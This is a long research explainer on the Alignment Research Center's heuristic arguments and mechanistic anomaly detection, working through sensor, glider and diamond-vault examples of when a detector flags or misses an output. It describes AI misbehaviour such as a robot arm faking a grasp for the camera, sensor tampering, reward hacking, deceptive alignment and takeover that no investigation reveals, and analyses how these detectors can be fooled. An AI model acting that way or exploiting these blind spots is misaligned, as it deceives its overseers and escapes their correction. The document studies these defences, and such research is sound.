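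A large calculation has far too many pairs and triples to track, so in the sparse version of the method, π lists the cumulants worth tracking. For f, a short list leading from the variance of z to the covariance of the two readings is enough to move the estimate from 0 to 1. This list is a small formal explanation. It shows that the average isn't 0 because the readings share a signal, and a computer can work out what follows from it.

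The sparse method can also give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. The method treats the missing covariance as 0, so it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. Christiano and colleagues knew of no similar fix for missing higher-order cumulants that doesn't take exponentially longer. Of their six properties, cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs.

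### The same output for different reasons

Multiplying out the brackets gives f = z² + za + zb + ab. The four terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 99.005% |
| za | 0.01 | 0.495% |
| zb | 0.01 | 0.495% |
| ab | 0.0001 | 0.005% |
| All four | 2.0201 | 100% |

Here the behavior is the variation of f on the trusted data, and each term counts as a mechanism. If the developers set ε at 0.1%, the rule for dropping minor mechanisms lets them drop only the term ab.

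Two new inputs then arrive. The first is a weak signal with no noise (z = 0.3), and the second has no signal (z = 0) but both noises are 0.3. The output is 0.09 for both. Without ab, the explanation correctly gives 0.09 for the first input but incorrectly gives 0 for the second. So the developers let the first through and flag the second, where the sensors agree only because their noises match.

This verdict depends on measuring the output from zero. ARC's general version of the proposal uses the difference from the average, f(x\*) − E[f]. In the input with matching noises, the missing signal lowers f by 1 and ab raises it by 0.09, which leaves the output 0.91 below the average of 1. The normal mechanism then accounts for nearly everything, and ab is a small correction. Measuring from zero also has a problem, since ab is larger than z² whenever the signal is close enough to zero. That happens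 on about one trusted input in twenty, so a test that flagged all of those would be useless.

The verdict also depends on how we write f. Let u be the average of the two readings and v half the difference between them. Then f = u² − v² for every input. On the trusted data, u² contributes 2.02005 to the variance and v² contributes 0.00005, so the developers may drop v². But when both noises are 0.3, u is 0.3 and v is 0, so u² alone gives the full output of 0.09 and nobody flags the input. The function, the data and ε are the same as before. Someone has to choose the terms before calculating how much each one contributes, and the calculation doesn't determine that choice.

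### From a product to a network

The 2024 paper describes how G would detect anomalies in a real model. Let M be a neural network and L(x, M(x)) its loss on an input x, which is low when the output looks good. M has low average loss on its training data D and low loss on a new input x\*. In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues' example, M is a financial assistant whose loss is low on D because it makes good decisions, but low on x\* because it sets up a money-laundering scheme that the loss function doesn't detect.

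With no arguments, G should treat M as a network with random weights and estimate a high loss. The developers search for a set of arguments Π that brings the estimate for the training data down, so that

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π)

is low. Π then explains why M does well on D. Next they compute

G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π).

If the loss estimated from the explanation is also low on x\*, the reasons M does well on D also explain why it does well on x\*. If the estimated loss is high even though the real loss is low, the method flags x\*.

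Running the model already shows that the loss is low. The developers estimate it to learn whether Π implies that low loss, and only a program that is not allowed to do its own arithmetic can answer that. For the same reason, Π has to stay small. If it included every step of M's computation on x\*, the estimate would equal the true loss, and the method would never flag anything. The two formulas don't limit the size of Π, so the limit has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the rule about dropping minor mechanisms or from a penalty for each argument.

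Eric Neyman, one of the paper's authors, also explains the idea without formulas in a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments*. The talk starts with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

One could try to catch such tricks by looking for unusual activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. Neyman objects that a simple outlier detector gives every direction in the space of activations equal weight, though some affect behavior far more than others. It may also miss anomalies that aren't a linear function of the activations. Neyman would instead look for the features that causally explain why the model earns high reward on the trusted data, then use only those features to predict its reward on x\*. If the prediction is lower than the real reward, the model did well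 for some other reason. A feature could be as simple as the product of three activations. That product can be unusual even when each activation is within its usual range, so checking them one by one would miss it.

Neyman's version makes it clearer why the explanation has to be causal, because a feature that only accompanies good performance on D might also accompany a fake. It has the same problem with size, since enough features can predict the reward on any input.

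### Putting a price on explanations

One way to keep Π small is to penalize its size. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues suggested a rough version of this, which scores an explanation by how likely it makes the fact, minus a penalty for the explanation's length. The penalty counts against brute-force proofs, such as showing that a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1 by checking all 2ⁿ cases. They count such a proof as an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ steps that each happen to work out. They added that length is too crude a measure of how surprising an explanation is.

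The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, works through an example. It measures everything in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. A final OR gate joins its top and bottom halves, which use the same inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each of those outputs is like a coin toss that came up TRUE.

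| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. On its own, the pattern of NOT gates removes barely more surprise than it adds to the explanation. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so an OR of the two is always TRUE. ARC made the circuit by choosing a random top half and attaching a negated copy of it, so there should be nothing more to find.

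These numbers depend on what we assume is ordinary. Noticing the final OR takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits, and if 99% of gates in such circuits were ORs, it would take about a hundredth of a bit. The starting figure of 256 likewise assumes that an unexplained circuit outputs TRUE half the time. Statisticians call the set of cases used for comparison a reference class, and nothing in the circuit determines which one to use. Here the choice is easy because the person doing the calculation also built the circuit.

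For a trained network, the obvious reference class is networks with random weights. ARC also proposes checking the total surprise against the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This check at least ties the calculation to the network's actual training, though the developers would need to know how much of that training went into the one behavior.

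Surprise accounting doesn't prevent cherry-picking either. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note that cherry-picked arguments would distort G's estimates just as before, but that the surprise penalty would help a search find short arguments that explain a lot. Those aren't always the arguments an anomaly detector needs. In the example with the two sensors, u² alone explains almost all of the variance, and I expect any sensible set of penalties to favor it over z² + za + zb.

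 That explanation lets the matching noises through.

### Competing with sampling

The usual way to learn a model's average behavior is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the more concrete target of matching this method. Its paper *Competing with sampling* states the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation of a model can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

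In the full statement, the model takes a context c and a random input x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. For each architecture there should be one estimator G. For any weights, there should be an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the weights in length, with which G meets three requirements at every tolerance δ:

- it takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the model 1/δ² times;
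- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than sampling would give with 1/δ² runs;
- it is mechanistic.

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, π could simply contain the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. In the square-root example, the first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.75. Sampling would therefore estimate the whole sum as 20 × 4.75 = 95. A mechanistic estimator still assumes an average of 4.5 for the other sixteen digits and returns 91. In ARC's own example, a model with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that G checks, but G's only argument gives an average of 0. Sampling would return 1, while G should return 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0. To return 1, G needs an argument for why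 the model always outputs 1.

ARC expects such arguments to exist because a large departure from the naive estimate shouldn't happen by chance. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, which adds its earlier hope that a second algorithm can build π alongside the training, in about the time the training takes.

The best result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any of them. They proved that the algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling but is faster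 by a factor of n, the width of the network, when the number of layers is fixed, the nonlinear functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough.

In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

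This is a proof that the presumption of independence can work in actual neural networks, which ARC didn't have in 2022. But random weights contain no learned mechanisms, so there is nothing yet for π to explain. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and suggest that for trained ones it may be necessary to separate the weights into structured and random parts. ARC had already found that even when training changes only the last layer of a two-layer network, the cumulants that matter need not be the low-order ones, so the method may drop some that matter.

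The matching sampling principle leaves a further gap for anomaly detection, because the principle is about averages and an anomaly is a single output. Putting the whole input into the context c doesn't close this gap. Nothing random remains, so sampling gets the exact answer by running the model once, and G can do the same. The estimate is then perfect but doesn't explain why the model produced that output. A proof of the principle would therefore supply the explanations that anomaly detection needs, but not a test of whether an explanation accounts for a particular output.

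### ARC's work in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the post that reported the lack of a well-defined conjecture, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate. The author, a researcher at ARC, thinks that working anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to avoid correction, and reward hacking, where it earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. But he can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

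According to the post, explaining trained networks remains an unsolved problem. ARC has no nontrivial case in which it fully understands how to find structure and pass it to an estimator, and the author would treat continued failure on toy examples as a serious warning. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, nobody could feasibly find it by studying the finished weights. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record structure as it forms.

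Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026, after working on AI policy in government. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) plans to spend most of the following six months on the research agenda, which he describes as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a behavior, it can also produce the explanation. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and says that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

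The case for the first bet comes from the history of mathematics. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal definition they were judging their own arguments. The estimate is decent evidence that explanations exist for phenomena mathematicians find interesting, but much weaker evidence about a network with trillions of weights, which nobody selected for being easy to understand.

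Progress on the second bet is easier to check. In the comments on the post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that no other interpretability approach can either. Christiano says it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks.

*Returning to ARC* barely discusses anomaly detection. According to a footnote, explanations should help to define goals in terms of the *causes* of what people observe, but ARC hasn't worked on this much recently because Christiano still expects finding explanations to be the main difficulty. In the comments, Christiano says he doesn't expect an estimator ever to report that a model is "trying to take over". Instead, one would ask how likely it is that an investigation would turn up something terrible, and the estimate would jump when the model began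 trying to take over. This fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal, which is the same problem as the picture in front of the camera. Christiano accepts that this problem will eventually require separate philosophical work on how to refer to causes.

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that even a complete explanation of a model wouldn't be enough, because whether an action is helpful or manipulative depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances, and the weights don't determine which differences in the computation matter for that. Anomaly detection partly addresses this objection, since developers only have to collect examples of good behavior, not define it. But the examples then have to determine which reasons count as the same. In the two-sensor case they didn't, because the same trusted data fit both z² + za + zb and u², and only one of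 these raises a flag when the noises match.

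## One reason split into thousands: how finely mechanisms may be divided

In the two-sensor example, rewriting one formula changed the verdict on one input. In the glider example, the developers can go from accepting nearly every glider to flagging nearly every glider just by dividing the same explanation into more pieces.

In that example, which uses invented figures, gliders that form after the start explain 90% of the correlation between the sensors, starting gliders explain 9.99%, and acorns explain 0.01%. With ε at 0.1%, the developers could drop only the acorns.

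Now suppose a more thorough researcher sorts the later gliders by where and when they form. This gives 2,000 groups of equal size, each explaining 0.045% of the correlation. Everything in the new explanation is true, and it contains more about gliders than the old one did. But the developers may now drop any one group, because the rest still explains 99.955% and they require only 99.9%. They may even drop two groups and the acorns together, which comes to exactly 0.1%. Every later glider belongs to some group, and the sub-explanation without that group explains none of the pattern the glider causes. So the developers flag every glider that formed after the start.

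The test still accepts gliders from the starting grid, because nobody has divided that 9.99%. It therefore accepts the rare kind of glider while rejecting the common kind. If the starting gliders were split into 100 groups of 0.0999% each, the test would reject them too.

The change is abrupt. If a mechanism explains a share p and someone cuts it into m equal pieces, the developers may drop a piece as soon as

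p/m ≤ ε.

For p = 90% and ε = 0.1%, that happens at 900 pieces. With 899, every later glider passes, and with 900, none does.

The opposite mistake is to divide too little. Suppose π treats later gliders and acorns as a single mechanism, "something grows out of the debris and sets off both sensors", which explains 90.01%. The developers can't drop the acorns without dropping the gliders, so they accept both. In the extreme case π has only one piece, and the developers must keep it or have no explanation. A one-piece explanation of the diamond's picture might be that the camera shows whatever light reaches its lens. That explanation also covers a photograph held in front of the lens, so the developers would never flag the photograph.

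| How π is divided | Later glider | Starting glider | Acorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mechanisms | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
| Later gliders cut into 2,000 groups | Flagged | Accepted | Flagged |
| Later gliders and acorns merged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Everything merged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

ARC sets a minimum for how finely mechanisms must be divided. An explanation of why a model predicts a face on camera has to be specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a person will be there from one that predicts someone will tamper with the camera. A maximum is harder to specify.

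Developers would notice an explanation that is too fine if they tried the test on trusted inputs they had set aside, because it would flag about 90% of the glider patterns. An explanation that is too coarse would pass this check perfectly, since the trusted data contain hardly any tampering to miss. Merging pieces until the false alarms stop isn't a reliable fix, because the pieces have no labels. Given 2,000 pieces of 0.045% and one of 0.01%, developers can't tell from the sizes that the small one is an acorn and should stay separate.

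Lowering ε helps up to a point. With 2,000 groups, an ε of 0.02% works, because the developers can still drop the acorns but can't drop a group. With 9,000 groups, each explains 0.01%, as much as the acorns, so no ε lets the developers drop the acorns without also letting them drop a group.

Mechanisms may be divided this finely even when no researcher is trying to split them. ARC expects real models to be messy, and mentions that a thousand different heuristics might explain why a model's predicted images stay the same over time. If they were equally important, each would explain 0.1% of that consistency, and an ε of 0.1% would already be too large.

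### A condition that has nothing to do with gliders

This can go wrong with only two pieces. ARC describes a way to cut any explanation in two so that one half excludes whichever input you choose.

We can choose a fact X that is true of the new input and rare on the trusted data, even one as trivial as the state of a few particular cells. We can then split the argument about gliders into two halves, one for cases where X holds and one for cases where it doesn't. Together they explain the same behavior as the original argument. Because X is rare, the half for cases without X explains nearly all of the behavior by itself, so the developers may drop the other half. But only the dropped half covers the new input, so the developers flag that input.

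A suitable X is easy to find. In the scientists' model, each cell starts alive with probability 10%, so three chosen cells are all alive in 0.1³ = 0.1% of starting grids. In any new grid, we can choose three live cells far from both sensors and let X be the fact that those three are alive. If they have no effect on the sensors, the half without X explains 99.9% of the correlation, which is just enough. Lowering ε doesn't help, because using nine live cells makes the probability of X one in a billion, and a large grid has many more live cells to use. The developers end up flagging every input, including those from the same source as the trusted data.

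The split is logically valid. You can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if your proof of the second step never mentions X again. So the developers can't reject these arguments as invalid.

They could reject these explanations for being too long, since surprise accounting would count the words that name the three cells against them. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, also suggests penalizing complexity so that an explanation covers one mechanism and leaves out others, but doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. If a model secretly plans something terrible, "it normally acts normally" is a simpler but worse explanation than one that mentions the exceptions. ARC has suggested two ways to rule out the split by its structure instead.

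### Ignoring conditions that no step uses

Under ARC's first suggestion, an argument with an unused assumption still captures inputs where that assumption is false. The half without X assumes that the three distant cells aren't all alive, but its other steps don't depend on those cells: a glider forms, nothing gets in its way, and the rules carry it from A to B. Those steps all hold on the new input, so the half without X captures the pattern after all, and the developers have no reason to flag it.

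This also partly solves the problem of the 2,000 groups. If the groups differ only in where the glider formed, and the argument for why gliders form is the same everywhere on the grid, then the argument for one group applies to any other, and dropping a group changes nothing. I think the best candidate so far for a principle about how finely to divide mechanisms is that two pieces are the same mechanism if the argument for one still holds, unchanged, in the other's cases.

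But the groups might differ in substance. Suppose there are 2,000 kinds of collision between bits of debris, and each produces a glider through its own sequence of steps. An argument about one collision doesn't apply to the next, so under the principle they count as 2,000 mechanisms, each small enough to drop. The scientists would still regard them as one mechanism, because they only wanted to know whether a glider went by.

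It is also easy to make an argument use a condition it doesn't need. Instead of showing directly that the glider's path is clear, somebody could show that either the three cells are all alive or the path is clear, then add the assumption that the cells aren't all alive, and conclude that the path is clear. The argument now uses that assumption, so it fails on the new input. To detect this, the developers would have to search for other arguments that don't need the assumption, and ARC has no procedure for that.

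Heuristic explanations raise a further difficulty because they can leave out facts that would overturn them. A proof stays valid if you delete an assumption it never uses. But the estimate that a number near N has a 1/ln N chance of being prime doesn't take into account whether the number is even, and it is badly wrong for even numbers. So X may still be relevant to a heuristic explanation even if no step uses it, because nobody may have considered it. This matters less in the Game of Life, where the scientists can check each step in the actual grid. If an explanation is made of averages and correlations, they might have no such steps to check.

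### Choosing only from one fixed explanation

Under ARC's other suggestion, the developers find a single explanation π before the new input arrives, and afterwards they may only delete parts of it. If π doesn't mention the three cells, deleting parts of it can't produce an argument that does. In the original glider example, which has three mechanisms, this leaves only the seven sub-explanations the developers have already considered, so they can no longer use the trick with X.

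I find this the more convincing of the two against irrelevant conditions. But it doesn't rule out the 2,000 groups, because the fixed explanation can itself have 2,000 groups. How finely to divide is now decided earlier, when a person or program searches for π, and that search may well favor finer divisions. If some regions of the grid have more debris than others, gliders from those regions reach B less often, and an explanation that treats the regions separately predicts the sensors more accurately. Improving the explanation in this way could make the developers' test worse.

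The parts of π also have to be clearly defined. Mark Xu told Filan that he thinks of explanations as something like sets of mechanisms, but "not quite sets", because the mechanisms lie on top of one another. For example, starting gliders and later gliders both depend on the rules carrying a glider through empty space. If the developers can delete this step as a separate part, doing so removes 99.99% of the explanation. If the parts are whole routes from start to finish, they can delete the route for starting gliders and keep the step for later ones. The rule for ε assumes that the parts are routes, but a long list of deductions about a neural network may not divide into routes.

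Parts can also work against each other. *MAD Agenda* describes a problem with causal scrubbing that the method's own creators raised, which is that leaving things out of an explanation can make it look better. If you ignore one part of a network that pushes the output up and another that pushes it down, the two omissions can cancel. Suppose gliders alone would produce 120% of the observed correlation, and debris takes 20 points off. Somebody could leave out both the debris and any kind of glider that contributes 20 points. The rest still adds up to exactly 100%, so the explanation counts as plausibly good however small ε is, and the developers flag a glider that used to cause a sixth of the gliders' effect.

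### Terms in a sum, and a billion kinds of permanence

Christiano's requirement, stated in ARC's appendix on the rule, is that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that is free to sort individual cases into good and bad.

The difference is how much else you lose when you exclude an input. Each term in a sum applies to every input, so deleting the term for later gliders to exclude one awkward glider also loses 90% of the correlation on the trusted data. A classifier can reject the new input and still accept every trusted one. If such classifiers counted as sub-explanations, then for any new input, at least one of them would reject it.

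Christiano's requirement rules out an explanation that picks its cases after the fact, but a sum with enough terms behaves the same way. An explanation of a million trusted inputs could have one term for each, which would make it a list of cases written as a sum. Each term would explain a millionth of the behavior, so the developers could delete any of them and lose almost nothing, and no term would cover a new input. The requirement therefore works only if the terms are few, or at least large compared with ε, which again raises the question of who decides on the terms.

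Christiano supposes that ε is one in a billion and that a billion equally important factors make the diamond look safe, perhaps a billion different types of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay what and where they are). On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. That type explains one billionth of the behavior on the trusted data, which is exactly the share the developers may drop, so they can't distinguish it from sensor tampering.

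Christiano calls false alarms of this sort "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable". But in this example, the same thing happens with each of the other 999,999,999 types, so if each input relies on a single type, the developers flag every input. Whether that is manageable depends on his two replies.

One option is to make ε small enough. At half a billionth, the developers can no longer drop a type, and the input passes. But ε must still exceed the share of tampering on the trusted data, so they must be confident that tampering makes up less than one part in two billion. Inspection is impractical, because finding no tampering in n random samples would make them 95% confident only that its rate was below about 3/n, so they would need about six billion samples. They would instead have to rely on an argument, for example that the weak AI running the vault in those scenes couldn't have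 tampered with anything. If somebody then divides each type of permanence in two, the developers will need an even stronger argument.

The other reply is to ask the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons for the diamond's safety come up about as often as they normally do. Type 79,927,168 would then account for about a billionth of the plans, and nobody would have to decide whether it is good. If tampering accounts for at most a billionth of the trusted behavior, it also accounts for at most about a billionth of the plans, so the owner can pick one at random and be fairly safe. An AI searching hard for one good-looking plan might choose tampering every time, however rare it was in the trusted data. Requiring the AI to match the normal mix prevents this.

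I think this reply is better than the first because it holds however finely π is divided, provided that the match extends to whatever piece contains the tampering. However, it requires the AI to spread its plans over the usual reasons even when the situation calls for one in particular. And although it gives the owner a safe way to choose among plans, it doesn't show whether a given output came about for the normal reason, which was the original question.

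The billion types are also a problem for a simpler method that Xu described to Filan. Developers list every mechanism they saw in training, flag anything that isn't on the list, and add it if it turns out to be harmless. Xu expected that with a million samples from an unchanging source, the false alarm rate would be around one in a million, because the developers would already have seen anything more common. That is roughly right for any one mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can produce a much higher rate. A million samples can include at most a million of the billion types, or 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would rely on a type that isn't on the list.

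### Atoms and objects

People chose all of these divisions, but perhaps how a model works could determine them instead. A predictor with the diamond built in as a basic object computes nothing about atoms, so a mechanistic explanation of it doesn't mention them. A predictor that simulates physics, however, has two correct explanations. One describes atoms held in a potential well. The other is that hard objects keep their shape in the simulated scenes, and a diamond is a hard object. The second is a true generalization about the simulation, and it explains the same steady picture.

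The coarse and fine explanations often agree. If a thief hangs a photograph in front of the lens, both fail, because the light no longer comes from the diamond or its atoms. In the Game of Life, an explanation in terms of cells might separate later gliders by which of their four phases they first appear in. If the phases are equally common, each explains 22.5% of the correlation, which is far more than any sensible ε, so the extra detail doesn't change any verdict.

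They can also disagree about something harmless. Suppose a guard wipes the diamond with a cloth in one trusted scene in ten thousand. In the explanation about objects, wiping is one more thing that a hard object withstands, so it needs no separate mechanism. In the explanation about atoms, the diamond normally survives small random jostling from heat, but a cloth pressing on it is a different kind of disturbance and needs a separate argument for why the atoms stay put. That argument covers only 0.01% of the trusted data, so if ε is 0.1%, developers who use atoms may drop it and flag the next guard who wipes the diamond. Developers who use objects would not flag the guard, and neither group has made a mistake about the model.

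Describing mechanisms at the level of atoms wouldn't settle how finely to divide them, because exact arrangements of atoms almost never repeat. An explanation that treated each arrangement as a separate case would again be a list, with one entry per scene. In ARC's version, the arrangement stays *approximately* the same, which groups an enormous number of arrangements together, and the laws of physics don't determine how wide the groups should be.

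Two correct explanations of one behavior lead to different verdicts whenever the part responsible for an input is small enough to drop in one and too large to drop in the other. The same is true of two models that predict identical videos, one by simulating atoms and one by tracking objects. Anyone defining "the normal reason" would have to specify which explanation counts, or accept that the answer depends on more than the model's behavior and the trusted data.

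### Primes and numbers that pass for them

Two mechanisms might be distinct even when no efficient test can tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the example of the Fermat test for primes, which picks a random a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers.

Both pass because n has no repeated prime factor and, for every prime p dividing n, p − 1 divides n − 1. This is trivial when n is prime, since the only p is n itself. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, it takes several coincidences, because 2, 10 and 16 must all divide 560. An explanation that stops at the divisibility condition treats the two cases as having the same reason.

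Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers such as 561. If 561 were prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or −1 on division by 561 could have squares with remainder 1, but 67² also leaves remainder 1. But Christiano sees no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. He knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to tell them apart. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, as a theorem strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

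A commenter separated two senses of "distinguish". In the first, an efficient program exists that identifies the mechanism behind each input. In the second, an efficient method can produce such a program for any model. For primes, we have the program but no general method that would have found it. Anomaly detection requires such a method. Christiano thinks a method given only the model fails when the model has been deliberately scrambled, and he hopes for a method that also receives a hint no harder to learn than the model itself.

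## A wall, a tampered camera and a copied strawberry: new causes behind a normal appearance

How far back π traces an output's causes matters as much as how finely it divides them. In the robbery with the perfect replica, ARC reached its verdict by going back one step, from the arrangement of the diamond's atoms to the reason that arrangement persists. But if π goes back far enough, it includes everything that normally keeps the diamond safe, so a good new defense is as much of an anomaly as a robbery.

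### Three ways for the diamond to look safe

Christiano describes this problem in the same appendix to ARC's proposal that gives the rule for dropping minor mechanisms, and considers it more severe than the false alarms from a billion types of object permanence. The diamond can end up looking safe by three routes:

- nobody tries to steal it;
- somebody tries, and a clever defense stops them;
- somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors, which go on showing a diamond.

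Suppose the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, although the model understands how to stop one. The absence of thieves then explains nearly all of the good pictures. The model may still give clever defenses and sensor tampering a probability of, say, one in a million each. With ε at 0.1%, the developers may drop either or both from the explanation.

Now a robber arrives, and the AI proposes to build a wall. A sub-explanation without clever defenses accounts for none of the good picture that follows, so the developers flag the wall. If the AI proposes to tamper with the cameras instead, they flag that too. The two plans have equal shares of the trusted data, so no other choice of ε would separate them.

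Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, thinks the most important uses of AI will typically be of this kind. A drug for a cancer that nobody has cured can't work "for the normal reason", because there is no earlier cure to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but may have become healthy in some new way. Mark Xu made the same distinction to Filan, saying that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason".

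Xu's partial solution is for the developers to ignore how the AI came up with its plan and examine only the path from the chosen action to the prediction that the cameras will show a diamond. Filan tried this out on a case in which the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond safe only by beating him at chess. The AI has never had to think about chess before, and the developers would ignore that thinking because it lies outside the path, but they would still have to examine the game itself. Walls kept the diamond safe in training and now a chess victory does, and Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism.

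A test with this flaw would still be useful. ARC points out that an AI could carry out plans no human understands, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera through the same mechanism. If the aim is to catch a model that turns against its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people investigate. Eliciting latent knowledge is more demanding, because the owner needs to know about the diamond in exactly those situations.

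### A gun that fires gliders

The Game of Life has a case similar to the wall. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps sending out gliders. If one forms near the scientists' sensors, its gliders may each pass through A and then B, and anyone watching the grid would say that a glider caused the A-B pattern. But π also covers how gliders form, and in ARC's version they appear at random in the starting grid. Gliders from a gun don't, so the scientists flag them. ARC thinks this is reasonable for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders.

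They could add glider guns to the trusted data if they had examples they were sure of, but they may not have any. ARC imagines that guns appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors well enough to fool whoever labels the examples.

Shortening π so that it began with "a glider passes through A" would also work, because then it wouldn't matter where the glider came from. But the scientists would have to know where in a long series of deductions to cut, and nothing in the series marks the point at which a glider exists. Christiano doesn't think they can solve this with only one sensor. Everything on the path from the absence of thieves to the image on the camera helps explain the image, and ARC sees no way to use one sensor's readings to identify the point on that path where the diamond is.

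### Where the histories of two sensors meet

We can find that point with two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. The camera's reading depends on light from the diamond, and the plate's reading depends on the force the diamond exerts. If we trace the causes backward from each sensor, the diamond is the first one they share. They also share many earlier causes, such as a locked door and a lack of thieves. ARC calls the shared cause closest to the sensors the "latest" common cause.

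The camera and plate readings both depend on the diamond being there, whether nobody tries to steal it or a wall stops a thief. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake the camera reading in one way and the plate reading in another, and neither fake reading depends on the diamond.

Xu gave Filan a numerical example with a similar pair of sensors, a camera and a scale. The diamond is present in half of the trusted scenes and sets off both sensors, so both are on in 50% of scenes. If each sensor were on half the time but independently of the other, both would be on in 50% × 50% = 25% of scenes. The difference, 0.25, is the covariance of the two readings. It also equals the variance of the diamond's presence, 0.5 × 0.5, so the diamond accounts for all of the covariance.

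This only works if the diamond is sometimes missing from the trusted scenes. If it were always there, both sensors would always be on, so their covariance would be zero and there would be no correlation to explain. An owner whose diamond had never left the vault would have to take it out for a while with the sensors running.

Suppose each sensor also makes mistakes, wrongly detecting a diamond in 1% of the scenes that have none, independently of the other sensor. Both are then wrong in 0.01% of those scenes, or 0.005% of all scenes, while a diamond sets off both in 50% of all scenes. The developers can therefore assume that the sensors are never both wrong and still explain about 99.99% of the cases in which both are on.

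ARC's remedy adds a constraint to the earlier rule. The behavior to be explained is now both sensors showing a diamond at the same time, and a sub-explanation must still explain at least 1 − ε of it on the trusted data. It must also explain, on the new input, why the camera shows a diamond and, separately, why the plate does. Among the sub-explanations that meet these conditions, the developers look for the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. If it leaves that agreement unexplained, they flag the input.

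The added constraint stops the developers from dropping the wall, because without the wall nothing explains why the camera still shows a diamond after a robber came. With the wall, the diamond is on the plate. Because of the trusted data, the developers already have to keep the step from "the diamond is there" to "both sensors show it". So they have to conclude that both sensors are on.

For simple explanations that track variances and covariances, ARC lists which links a sub-explanation could keep:

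| Link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Yes | The trusted data require it |
| Clever defense → diamond safe | Yes | Explains each reading after the AI stops a thief |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good | Yes | The trusted data require it |
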